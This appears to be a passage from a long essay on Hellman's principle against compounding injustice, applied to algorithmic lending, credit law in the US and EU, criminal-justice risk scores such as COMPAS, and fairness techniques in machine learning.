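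Tests in 2025 found clearer gaps. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used real loan applications and varied only the applicant's apparent race, which was stated or implied through a name and location. Several generations of models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical files. The gaps were largest for risky loans. An earlier version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2025), reports that telling the model to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals. The same instruction cut the average gap in interest rates by 60 per cent, according to National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*.

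*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tested what interest rates five AI models would offer when the prompt stated the applicant's race. When the prompt gave few other details, three of the models showed a racial gap of at least 13.1 basis points (0.131 percentage points), the raw gap found in an earlier study of mortgage lending. The gaps generally shrank when the prompt gave more details, but in four of the models they were still larger than the gap the earlier study found after controlling for similar details.

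The newer models may be fairer, but the tests also differed in how they conveyed race and which decisions they required, so comparing their results doesn't show how much the models have improved.

Even a perfect result on such a test would not answer Hellman's objection. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. Within each pair, the applications have the same income, credit score and loan-to-value ratio, and differ only in whether the name sounds Black or white. A model that treats both members of every pair alike would give Darnell the same answer as a white man with the same record. But Darnell's record would have been better without discrimination, and the test holds constant the financial facts through which employers' discrimination affects the lender's decision.

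Telling a model to be unbiased has the same limit. Bowen and colleagues found that when models didn't know the applicant's race, their recommendations closely matched real lenders' decisions. A model that ignores race will therefore probably reproduce much of the existing racial difference in approvals, for the reasons Bhutta and colleagues found.

### When the reason would change the decision

Whether the lender should approve Darnell depends on what both of them stand to gain or lose. Suppose a loan earns the lender $1,000 if he repays and costs it $5,000 if he defaults. If *p* is the probability of repayment, the lender breaks even when

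1,000 × p = 5,000 × (1 − p)

which gives a *p* of 83.3 per cent. This is close to the limit that Darnell's lender uses, a 15 per cent risk of default. Darnell's probability of repaying is 80 per cent, so the lender can expect to lose $200 on him:

0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 5,000 = −200

The loan looks better from Darnell's side. Suppose it is worth $2,250 to him if he repays and costs him $4,000 if he defaults. On average it benefits him by $1,000, so refusing it costs him that much:

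0.8 × 2,250 − 0.2 × 4,000 = 1,000

The lender thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that discrimination explains why the applicant falls short, so *q* is 0.6. The formula λqh gives the compounding reason a weight of λ × 0.6 × 1,000, or 600λ. This exceeds the lender's loss of $200 only if λ is more than one third.

The comparison leaves out the ordinary reason against causing the harm itself, which counted in Aliyah's case. If the lender gave Darnell's $1,000 full weight, it would approve him even with λ at zero. It would also have to lend at a loss to every other applicant who would gain more than the lender lost, whatever their history. Few people think a business must do that. The example therefore assumes that the lender may normally disregard what an applicant would gain from an unprofitable loan, and the question is whether injustice gives it a reason to consider that gain. If lenders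 should always give applicants' interests considerable weight, injustice changes fewer decisions.

A larger λ lowers the probability of repayment that the lender should require. The table shows by how much, with *q* fixed at 0.6. Its last column uses a higher cost of default to the borrower.

| λ | Lowest acceptable probability if default costs the borrower $4,000 | Lowest acceptable probability if default costs the borrower $9,000 |
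|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1/3 | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| 1 | 75.9% | 81.6% |
| 3 | 70.7% | 80.8% |

The figure in the middle column never falls below 64 per cent, however large λ becomes. At 64 per cent, an applicant can expect to lose as much from defaulting as they gain from repaying, so refusing them a loan does not make them worse off.

### Loans that harm borrowers

If default would cost Darnell $9,000, the loan is worth nothing to him on average:

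0.8 × 2,250 − 0.2 × 9,000 = 0

Refusing him then adds no harm, so *h* is zero and the anti-compounding reason disappears, even if the lender is certain that discrimination caused his low salary and thinks compounding injustice is very serious. If his probability of repaying were 75 per cent, the loan would leave him worse off on average, so refusing it would benefit him.

Eidelson's example of borrowers who lose their homes under relaxed criteria has the same structure, but because he is concerned with patterned inequality, he would also count how foreclosures affect other people. If several families on one street default, their neighbours may suffer too, so a bank's looser criteria could worsen this inequality even if the average borrower gained a little.

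Lydia Liu and colleagues analysed the problem mathematically in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). In their model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. They examined how a disadvantaged group's average score changes under two lending rules. One requires the lender to approve the same share of applicants in every group, and the other requires it to approve the same share of those who would repay. Either rule can raise the group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on how low a score the lender must accept to approve enough borrowers.

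In the simulations, a repaid loan added 75 points to a borrower's credit score and a default took away 150, so a loan raised the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment was above two thirds. Each additional loan to someone below that threshold lowers the group's expected average score. A lender that makes such loans to narrow the gap in approvals can therefore widen the gap in credit scores later.

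That model covers a single round of lending. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020) simulated many rounds in *Fairness Is Not Static* and found that analysing one decision at a time can be misleading about long-run effects. Early loans can affect later ones, since defaulting can keep someone out of the market for years and repaying can make the next loan cheaper.

But a borrower's credit score can fall without their life getting worse. Someone who defaults after six years may have spent those years in a better school district, and might reasonably take the risk again. The lender should be cautious about refusing Darnell for his own good, because he probably knows more than it does about what a house is worth to him and whether relatives would help him through a bad month. He may know less than the lender about how often people like him default, but the lender can tell him.

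The cost of default also depends partly on the lender. If the lender let borrowers who lose their jobs pause their payments, or helped them sell before foreclosure, a default might cost Darnell $4,000 instead of $9,000. The loan would then be worth offering, and refusing it would again extend the harm of discrimination. A lender that makes default ruinous shouldn't be exempt from the principle just because its loans are bad for people. It should first ask whether it could afford to offer a safer one.

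### Who should pay

Someone has to bear the $200 the lender expects to lose on Darnell's loan. The lender could take the loss out of its profits, although it had no part in the original discrimination. A profitable bank could absorb such small losses for some time, but a small lender in a poor city, where many applicants resemble Darnell, might go out of business.

Other borrowers could pay instead. If a bank that makes 10,000 loans a year lent to another 500 people like Darnell, it would expect to lose $100,000, which it could recover by charging each of the 10,000 an extra $10. But rivals that make no such loans could undercut it, which is the same problem the insurer faces when it spreads the cost of covering victims of abuse. Some of the 10,000 will also have suffered discrimination themselves and only just qualified. By raising their payments, the bank would be charging badly off people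 to help others like them, though it wouldn't be compounding injustice, because it wouldn't be acting on any effect of the wrongs they suffered.

The public could share the risk through a guarantee. Suppose the government paid the lender $1,000 of the $5,000 it loses on each default. The lender would then break even on Darnell:

0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 4,000 = 0

The guarantee would cost taxpayers an average of $200 per loan. Since the lender would no longer lose money, any λ above zero would favour approving him. The lender would still bear most of the loss on a default, so it would have reason to check that borrowers could pay.

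The case for public money is strongest when the state committed the injustice, as it did by underfunding Aliyah's school or excluding Black families from government-backed mortgages. It is weaker for Darnell, whom private employers turned away. Ideally those employers would pay, but nobody could trace them all and work out each one's share of the $200. A government that failed to enforce laws against hiring discrimination also has some responsibility.

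Lending to some of the people banks now overlook might cost nobody anything. Rouzer cites an estimate that financial institutions would bring in $2 billion more a year if Black customers had the same access to financial products as white customers. But that figure is revenue, not profit. The lender in the example would receive payments from many borrowers like Darnell and still lose money on them as a group.

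### Credit discrimination law in the United States

A law that bound every lender would stop rivals from undercutting the one that lends to Darnell. For almost fifty years, US credit law included a partial rule of this kind. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds including race and sex. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the regulation implementing the Act, Regulation B, contained an "effects test" from 1977 that extended the ban to indirect discrimination, or disparate impact.

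In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. On April 22, 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test and declared that the Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on July 21. In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

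Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* quotes the CFPB's view that the Act lacks the language about effects found in other discrimination statutes, and that the original regulators relied only on the legislative history. The National Consumer Law Center replies that Congress, the courts and earlier regulators have consistently supported the effects test.

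Two lawsuits challenge the change. Fair housing groups and two firms filed the first in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. They didn't ask the court to suspend the new rule while it considers the case, and the parties have until January 12, 2027 to finish their written arguments, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal news site. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second in Massachusetts on October 29. Lenders must follow the new rule unless a court sets it aside.

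Darnell would still have some protection because he wants a mortgage. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans, and the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under it (NCSHA, *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*). He couldn't rely on that Act for a credit card, a personal loan or an ordinary car loan. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the change will matter most for these kinds of loans.

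The government is also withdrawing its own rules on housing. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to delete its regulations on disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and leave the matter to the courts. That would remove HUD's standard for judging claims, but it wouldn't overturn the 2015 decision. In August, HUD (2026) proposed to remove similar provisions that apply to organisations receiving its funds. The Justice Department made the equivalent change to its own rules in December 2025.

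States can still go further. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and in September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards choices based on race (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). HUD makes the same argument about its own regulations. An organisation that could be liable for unequal results must monitor them by race, and the easiest way to avoid liability may be to treat racial groups differently until the results even out.

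This is a reasonable worry about a rule that lawyers enforce by counting outcomes. It has less force against Hellman's principle, which applies only when injustice explains a particular applicant's disadvantage, and so gives no reason to favour a Black applicant who has suffered no such disadvantage. But a lender that used race to estimate *q* would be classifying applicants by race, which US law forbids in almost all lending. The lender would have to use other evidence, such as the funding of an applicant's school, and its estimate would often be less accurate.

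Regulation B used to give lenders another way to act on the reason. Through *special purpose credit programmes*, they could offer loans on special terms to groups that ordinary lending left out, and some programmes used race or sex to define the group. The CFPB's new rule prohibits using race or sex in this way, and adds requirements for profit-making lenders that want to run programmes on any other basis. A bank might still design a programme for people whose parents never owned a home. It would include Nicole, but also many people whose families suffered no injustice, and it would exclude Darnell if his parents had bought a house.

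Hellman thinks a thorough commitment to the anti-compounding principle favours strong laws against indirect discrimination. She also sees some reason to treat indirect discrimination more leniently than direct discrimination, which is more likely to demean people. The CFPB's position is much more lenient, since it leaves no liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for unintended effects.

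### Credit scoring in the European Union

European law still prohibits indirect discrimination in lending. Directives on race and sex cover services that businesses offer to the public, and a lender that uses a neutral rule with unequal effects must show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Predicting repayment is clearly a legitimate aim, but showing that no less exclusionary rule would predict it about as well is harder. Hellman asks researchers to look for much the same kind of alternative.

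The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Their developers must manage risks to fundamental rights, examine training data for bias and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The Act doesn't require a lender to find out why an applicant is a poor risk.

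Data protection law gives applicants more control over individual decisions. In 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. People then have a right to human review and can contest the result. Darnell could use such a review to explain that employers had discriminated against him, although the reviewer would have no duty to give that any weight.

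A newer directive on consumer credit, which applies from November 2026, bars lenders from using health data to assess whether a borrower can repay. If Darnell wanted a car loan, that would remove one of the three predictors that count against him, but the directive doesn't cover mortgages. EU rules on both kinds of loan require lenders to consider a borrower's income, and US rules do the same for most mortgages unless the borrower has enough assets. A lender would therefore usually have to consider Darnell's low salary, even though discrimination caused it.

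## Criminal justice

In Hellman's early-release case, a history of child abuse helps a state predict which prisoners will reoffend. Eidelson reports that Hellman thinks the state has "a strong reason" to leave this history out of its predictions, even though including it would make them more accurate. Suppose the state estimates that Luke, a prisoner, has a 20 per cent risk of committing a violent crime in the coming year based on the rest of his record, and a 30 per cent risk when it also counts the abuse. If the extra ten points keep him in prison, he serves another year because he was abused as a child.

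Luke may have no right to leave before his sentence ends, but Aliyah had no right to a job at the bookshop either. The state refuses to release Luke because he was abused. He would have gone home if nobody had abused him, so the refusal extends the harm of the abuse.

Mistakes can do more harm here than in lending, and the harm falls on people who did not choose the risk. Darnell's lender chose to risk its money, but anyone Luke attacks had no say in his release. Suppose another year in prison would do Luke 10 units of harm, and a violent crime would do its victim 40. At a risk of 30 per cent, releasing him does an expected 0.3 × 40 = 12 units of harm, so the state would keep him if it counted only these harms. With λ at 0.5 and q at 1, the compounding reason adds 5 units to the case for release, and the total of 15 outweighs the 12. The reason changes the decision whenever his risk is between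 25 and 37.5 per cent. If the crime would do 100 units of harm, that range falls to between 10 and 15 per cent, and Luke, at 30 per cent, stays in prison.

Luke's likely victims may be badly off too, since many people who leave prison go back to poor neighbourhoods. Suppose the person most at risk is a neighbour who also suffered abuse as a child. Releasing Luke wouldn't compound the injustice to her in Hellman's sense, because nothing that happened to her is the state's reason for releasing him. So the anti-compounding principle adds weight only to Luke's side, while prioritarian regard adds weight to both. If p is 0.5 for each of them, the harms become 15 for Luke and 18 for the neighbour, and the state should not release him. Adding the compounding reason raises Luke's figure to 20, which favours release again.

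The neighbour could reasonably ask why the state gives extra weight to the abuse Luke suffered and none to the abuse she suffered. A defender of Hellman can answer that the principle limits what the state may do to people because of wrongs they have suffered, and that the state isn't using the neighbour's past against her. That answer is coherent, but she still bears the risk that Luke will attack her. Hellman accepts that danger can be decisive in the case of the abusive partner, and the same must be true here when the risk is high or the likely crime is grave.

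### Arrests and offending

The early-release case assumes that the state's predictions are right. Courts usually can't observe crime itself, so they rely on arrest records, which depend on where the police look as well as who offends. Hellman therefore treats unjust policing as a source of accuracy-affecting injustice.

Imagine two neighbourhoods, Eastside and Westside, with 1,000 residents each. In each, 100 people commit a crime in a given year. The police unjustly patrol Eastside more heavily and arrest 40 of its offenders, but only 20 of Westside's. A tool that predicts crime from these arrest records would wrongly rate Eastside's residents as twice as dangerous. Comparing its predictions with later arrests won't expose the error, because if the patrols continue, the police will again arrest twice as many people in Eastside.

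One remedy is to count only arrests for violent crime, which are probably less subject to bias, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Another is to count convictions instead of arrests. The commission that designed Pennsylvania's sentencing tool switched from new arrests to new convictions after public opposition, according to *Compounding Injustice* (Laufer, 2019), a Princeton engineering thesis on prediction in Philadelphia's courts.

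Conviction records are also flawed, because convictions depend partly on who can pay bail. Laufer collected 4,889 Philadelphia bail decisions from February to April 2019. About 32 per cent of Black defendants stayed in jail for some time before trial, compared with 22 per cent of other defendants. Nearly all of those jailed had unpaid bail. Other researchers have found that detention before trial makes defendants more likely to plead guilty. A system trained on convictions may therefore learn partly to identify people who couldn't afford bail.

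In cases like these, the court already has a reason to correct the data, since nobody should lose their liberty because of a false prediction. Under the anti-compounding principle, the error is also worse than an equally large clerical error, because the court extends the injustice of the patrols. That gives the court a reason to correct this error first and, if no better data exist, to be lenient. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the law professor Sandra Mayson goes further and argues that a risk can't justify coercion at all if the state can't measure it without racial distortion.

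Now suppose that the police patrol both neighbourhoods equally, but 100 people offend in Eastside and 50 in Westside, because the state segregated the city and left Eastside with poor schools and few jobs. The arrest records now reflect a real difference in offending, so the court no longer has reason to doubt their accuracy. Hellman's principle still gives it a reason to hesitate before counting them against Eastside's residents. If people mostly offend near home, the same injustice also leaves Eastside with more crime, so its residents have a greater need for protection as well as a stronger claim to leniency as defendants.

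Real records usually mix the two problems. If 100 people offend in Eastside and 50 in Westside, and the police catch 40 per cent of Eastside's offenders but only 20 per cent of Westside's, they will make 40 arrests in Eastside and 10 in Westside. Correcting for the patrols would reduce Eastside's figure from four times Westside's to twice. Eidelson thinks that biased data and real differences each account for a significant part of the gaps in algorithms' predictions about disadvantaged groups.

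### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about risk scores was about how a tool should distribute its mistakes, which is a different question. Lippert-Rasmussen applies his proportionality duty to COMPAS, a program that bases its scores on answers to a questionnaire. COMPAS doesn't use race, but a published version of the questionnaire asks whether the defendant's parents were ever arrested or jailed, which is the sort of evidence that counts against Brett.

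In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS risk scores of several thousand people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9 per cent of Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants had received a medium or high risk score. Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated 28.0 per cent of Black defendants and 47.7 per cent of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

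Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a score meant much the same whatever a defendant's race. In ProPublica's own figures, 63 per cent of Black defendants with medium or high scores reoffended, compared with 59 per cent of white defendants with those scores. Both sides' calculations were correct, and researchers soon proved that no realistic tool could have met both sides' standards of fairness.

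The invented example in the table shows why. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people the tool flags as high risk reoffend, and the tool misses 40 per cent of those who reoffend. But the groups have different *base rates*, meaning that different shares of their members reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Rightly flagged as high risk | 300 | 180 |
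| Wrongly flagged as high risk | 200 | 120 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 17% |

The tool wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in group A who would not have reoffended, but only 120 of the 700 in group B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova expressed the relationship in a formula:

f = (b / (1 − b)) × ((1 − v) / v) × (1 − m)

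Here *f* is the *false positive rate*, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags. *b* is the base rate, *v* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *m* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. If *v* and *m* are the same for two groups but *b* differs, *f* must differ too. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for numerical scores. Unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a score can't be calibrated in each group while also having the same average for reoffenders in both groups and the same average for non-reoffenders in both groups.

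Philosophers still disagree about which measure matters, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Hedden argues that calibration within each group is the only statistical measure that fairness requires, because without it the same score would be different evidence about different people. Babic and Johnson King (2025) treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence that a tool's user cares less about one group. Hellman thinks such a difference only suggests unfairness, because base rates also affect the ratio.

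None of these measures can detect compounding, because they use only people's scores, their groups and whether they reoffended. Suppose group A has a higher base rate in one city because its members are younger, and young people offend more. In another city, the two groups don't differ in age, but group A has a higher base rate because the state unjustly underfunded its schools. Every figure in the table could be identical in the two cities, although only the second has an injustice to compound.

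Laufer makes a related point with an extreme example in which every Black defendant is convicted again and no other defendant is, perhaps because the police search only Black people. A tool that predicted this perfectly would pass every test in the COMPAS dispute, since it would make no mistakes.

Equalising the error rates also may not help anyone who has suffered injustice. A court could close the gap by detaining more harmless members of group B, raising that group's false positive rate to 40 per cent, without releasing anyone from group A.

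### One assessment after another

A defendant may face one assessment at the bail hearing, another at sentencing and several more when applying for parole. Each decision can change the facts that the next one relies on. In Philadelphia, according to research that Laufer cites, more than half of the people in jail awaiting trial could have left by paying a deposit of $1,000 or less. Suppose Tanya, an innocent defendant who can't pay, pleads guilty to go home to her children. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use for bail decisions, counts earlier convictions among its nine factors. If the police arrest Tanya again, the conviction will raise her score.

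Laufer argues that the usual tests of risk tools miss this process because they follow people for only a year or two after a single assessment. To look for it, he analysed 6,215 convictions from the first 12,066 case summaries filed in Philadelphia's main criminal trial court in 2011. He compared defendants who had similar risk scores, criminal records and charges but had received sentences of different lengths. He then added up any new sentences they received until two years after their minimum term ended.

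Each extra day in the original sentence was associated with an average of 0.129 extra days in later sentences, or about 47 days per extra year. Among 1,473 people convicted of a single drug-dealing offence, the average was 0.094 days. Black defendants seemed to receive more new prison time than white defendants, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

These figures don't establish that longer sentences cause later ones. Judges may have given longer sentences to people they rightly expected to reoffend, for example because they knew about juvenile records that Laufer's data left out. The model also explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in later sentences, so the length of a sentence is a poor predictor of any one person's later sentences.

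Stronger evidence comes from studies that compare defendants assigned by chance to strict or lenient judges. One study in Michigan found that sending people to prison instead of putting them on probation made them 18 to 19 percentage points more likely to be imprisoned again. Most of the increase came from parole violations rather than new felonies. Other studies Laufer cites found that prison had little or no effect on later crime. *Research roundup*, from the Prison Policy Initiative, an American group that campaigns against mass incarceration, describes a study of pretrial detention for minor offences. Defendants who spent at least a week in jail before trial faced 11 per cent more new minor charges within a month of their bail hearings than those the courts released.

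Laufer's mathematical model shows how such effects could accumulate. It is equivalent to *Pólya's urn*, a standard example in probability theory. An urn starts with one adverse ball and one favourable ball. Someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another of the same kind. Each draw stands for an assessment, and an adverse draw means that the court treats the person as high risk. The chance that the next draw is adverse is

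(1 + adverse draws so far) / (2 + all draws so far)

The chance of an adverse draw starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one adverse draw and 3/4 after two. The chance of three in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice the 1/8 it would be if earlier draws made no difference.

Over many draws, each person's risk settles near some value, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. People who began alike can therefore end up with very different records through luck alone. If each draw adds ten balls instead of one, an adverse first draw raises the chance of another to 11/12, and most people end up close to 0 or 1. If each draw adds a tenth of a ball's weight, an adverse first draw raises the chance to 52 per cent, and most people stay near the middle.

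The average risk doesn't change. After the first draw, half the people have a risk of 2/3 and half have 1/3, which still averages 1/2. Researchers who tracked only the average would find nothing wrong. For the same reason, if Black defendants start with a higher average risk than white defendants, the gap stays the same size in the urn model.

The gap widens only if each assessment is biased. Laufer models this by giving race a weight of 0.01 in each update, a bias small enough for ordinary tests to miss. He concludes that the risk of Black defendants eventually approaches 1 and that of white defendants approaches 0. This would take far more assessments than anyone faces. By his equation, ten updates would move the averages from 50 per cent to about 55 per cent for Black defendants and 45 per cent for white defendants, still a large effect for so small a bias.

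The urn model leaves out ways people recover. Every draw counts forever, whereas the Public Safety Assessment distinguishes recent failures to appear in court from older ones, and most people commit fewer crimes as they age. The model also assumes that risk depends entirely on the assessments, although some people are more dangerous than others when they first reach court. It is useful for illustrating how a process could work, but not for forecasting what will happen in Philadelphia.

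"Compounding" in Laufer's title is broader than Hellman's term, since disadvantage can accumulate in the urn without any injustice. If a court rightly convicts a man of burglary and his record later counts against his release, his disadvantages grow, but the later court doesn't compound a wrong. Tanya's case is different because a system that jails people for being poor led her to enter a false plea. A later court that relies on her conviction extends that injustice, even if the judge knows nothing about it. After several more hearings, her file may contain many entries of which only the first is unjust in itself, and it becomes very hard to tell how much of her score stems from that entry.

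### The state as wrongdoer and judge

A criminal court is part of the state, which may have caused the disadvantages that make a defendant look dangerous, whereas Aliyah's employer had nothing to do with her schooling. Hellman says the state is more responsible than the employer for Aliyah's lost opportunities, but doesn't ask whether this gives the state a stronger reason not to add to them.

Suppose Reece, one of Aliyah's classmates, leaves school barely able to read, finds no work and starts selling drugs. He moves between two countries, and courts in both consider whether to detain him. They have the same evidence, and detention would harm him equally in either place. If the court in his home country has more reason to hesitate, it must be because that country underfunded his school.

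Many people will think that compounding an injustice matters more when the actor committed the original wrong. The Fifth Circuit's decision about the paper mill depended on the company's own earlier discrimination. One could express this view in the formula λqh by giving λ a higher value for such an actor.

But Reece's home country may simply owe him compensation, which is a separate duty from not compounding injustice. It could pay him, or teach him to read, without giving him special treatment at a bail hearing. If it has done neither, detaining him looks worse, because the state is then using a disadvantage against him that it should already have repaired. The extra reason not to detain him is therefore weaker once the state has made serious amends.

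A judge might object that the school authority, not the court, harmed Reece. This is a fair point where the two have separate budgets and voters, as they often do in the United States. But a large employer is responsible for discrimination by any of its departments, and a state that divides its work among many bodies still acts for the same public.

The philosopher Erin Kelly argues in *Desert and Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2018) that a state shouldn't distribute punishment according to what individuals morally deserve, especially in an unjust society where disadvantaged groups are more likely to face criminal sanctions. If she is right, a court can't dismiss the effects of Reece's schooling by saying that he deserves whatever happens to him.

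Kelly's argument does not rule out detaining Reece. She allows that a system that aims to protect people's rights might still impose burdens on offenders, and detaining someone because he is dangerous needn't involve blaming him. Risk scores suit this forward-looking purpose better than they suit punishment for past acts. So if Reece has a complaint about detention that involves no judgement of his character, Hellman's principle is still needed to explain it.

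The state also creates new disadvantages for people it has punished. Kelly (2021), in *Is Blame Warranted in Applying Justice*, lists US practices such as years of solitary confinement, the loss of the vote, and laws that allow discrimination against former prisoners. Some of these may later make it harder to find work or housing, and many risk tools treat unemployment and unstable housing as signs of danger. If the original burden was unjust, the state compounds its own injustice when it uses the resulting disadvantage to judge a person's risk.

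The state's responsibility for past wrongs can also favour detention. If it neglected Eastside for decades, it failed both Reece and the people he might rob. Both can say that the state owes them more because of that neglect. Their claims differ somewhat, since the state itself would lock Reece up, whereas it would only fail to prevent a robbery. But someone who gives the state's history great weight in Reece's favour should also give it some weight in favour of protecting his potential victims.

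How much this matters depends on the stage of the case. A defendant awaiting trial is legally innocent. In *Taming Dangerousness*, Baughman (2024) argues that reformers and scholars have concentrated on danger and neglected the constitutional right to liberty before trial, which has made detention seem like the default. If she is right, the court should need a strong case for detaining Reece before it considers his schooling. A prisoner seeking parole has a weaker claim to liberty, so the reason not to compound injustice is more likely to decide the outcome. Baughman also says that liberty and public safety don't really conflict. This may be true of bail policy as a whole, but a court that releases many people will sometimes release one who then hurts somebody.

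### Support instead of detention

Suppose the state had a third option in Luke's case, to release him to supported housing with regular therapy, and that this would lower his risk from 30 to 20 per cent. The expected harm to victims would fall to 0.2 × 40 = 8 units, less than the 10 units of harm that another year in prison would do him. Leaving aside the cost of the programme, this option would be better than prison even if λ were zero.

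Mayson argues that the criminal justice system should respond to risk with support instead of restraint whenever it can, and that algorithms could then be valuable for identifying who needs help. Their mistakes would also do less damage. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a tool that wrongly flags more Black people than white people seems unfair to Black people if those flagged go to prison, but not if they receive a useful service.

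However, predicting who will reoffend doesn't show what would stop them. A score can show that a defendant will probably miss a court date, but not whether she needs a reminder, a lift or childcare. Chelsea Barabas and colleagues, whom Laufer discusses, therefore want researchers to use these data to suggest ways of lowering risk, and then test whether those methods work.

Many risk assessment tools already collect information about people's needs. Since the late 1970s, designers have added factors such as employment, drug use and housing, partly so that officials could direct help to the people who need it. But these factors can also raise a person's risk score, so a defendant who reports being homeless may be given housing or may be kept in jail longer.

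Support can also send people back to prison if it is mandatory. If Luke must attend therapy every week and the state locks him up for missing two sessions, his freedom depends on a condition that people without his history never face. The Michigan study suggests that such rules can return many people to prison who have committed no new felony. The state could avoid this by offering Luke therapy without threatening to imprison him if he stops going. Some people will remain too dangerous to release even with help, but the state can at least make their detention less harmful.

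A score's effect also depends on what officials do with it. In 2017, New Jersey virtually eliminated cash bail and began using risk assessments to guide release before trial. According to the Prison Policy Initiative, serious crime fell, and the share of people arrested for new crimes while awaiting trial rose by one percentage point. Other changes may explain the fall in crime, but the small rise in new arrests suggests that a state can stop jailing people because they can't afford bail without making the public much less safe.

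Pennsylvania's parole board used a machine-learning tool from 2013 to 2019. Richard Berk, who built it, found that reoffending among parolees fell significantly after the board began considering its forecasts, particularly for violent crime. Chicago Booth reports that the board stopped using the tool after the state's corrections department raised concerns about racial bias. Berk says the department misread the results. The fall in reoffending doesn't show how often the board kept someone in prison because of an earlier injustice, and answering the charge of bias wouldn't show it either.

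Albright (2019), as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that judges who could depart from a tool's bail recommendations were more likely to demand cash bail from Black defendants when the tool had not recommended it. Giving judges more discretion to account for past injustice might therefore hurt some of its victims. A safer rule would let judges depart from a score on these grounds only to release someone or impose lighter conditions.

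## Ways to build the reason into a system

A rule that lets judges depart from a risk score only towards leniency doesn't change the score. Developers can also act earlier, by changing the data, the training or the choice between finished models. Hellman's definition of compounding has two conditions, so there are two ways to avoid it. A lender can stop relying on an injustice and its effects, which ends its involvement, or keep relying on them but make sure its decision doesn't add to the harm.

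### Removing inputs

Amy's insurer could delete the history of abuse from its data. It would then charge her about the same as a similar customer, and its model would predict deaths a little less accurately. This works only if nothing else in the data reveals the abuse, but hospital visits and frequent moves may well reveal it. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) points out that machine learning is designed to find relationships between features and the target, so a model will probably recover a deleted relationship in a less obvious way. The paper cites a criminal justice case in which other variables together captured the whole correlation between a protected trait and the target.

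Deleting a feature can also hurt the people it was meant to protect. Using college admissions as an example, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that including variables such as race can increase both equity and efficiency. Suppose that applicants from underfunded schools who score 60 on an arithmetic test later do better work than applicants from good schools with the same score, because they learned what they know with little help. An employer that deletes the school from its data would then underrate Aliyah.

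### Searching among equally accurate models

Training usually involves random choices, such as which records a model learns from. If a developer trains the same kind of model many times, the resulting models may be about equally accurate but differ in how they treat groups. The developer can then choose, from the models that are accurate enough, the one with the smallest gap between groups.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this on public data about lending, employment and mortgages. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 per cent between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 per cent. After about 60 models, each new one was expected to narrow the gap by only hundredths of a per cent. The computing cost about $165 for some four million models, but each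 learned from at most 3,000 records. Real lenders have far more data, which makes training more expensive and probably leaves less variation between models to exploit.

Deliberately choosing which decisions to change works better than retraining a model and hoping the new one is fairer. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, started with the most accurate decisions and reversed those that added the fewest expected errors. If *p* is the probability that someone will repay, and the lender predicts whichever outcome is likelier, reversing the prediction adds an expected |2p − 1| errors. That is 0.04 for a person with a 52 per cent chance of repaying and 0.8 for a person with a 90 per cent chance. In two of three standard datasets, including one on German credit, this method removed the whole gap in selection rates and lowered accuracy by less than half a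 percentage point. In the third, removing the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. Taking the fairest of 40 random models within two points of the best model's accuracy would cut the German gap by 46 per cent.

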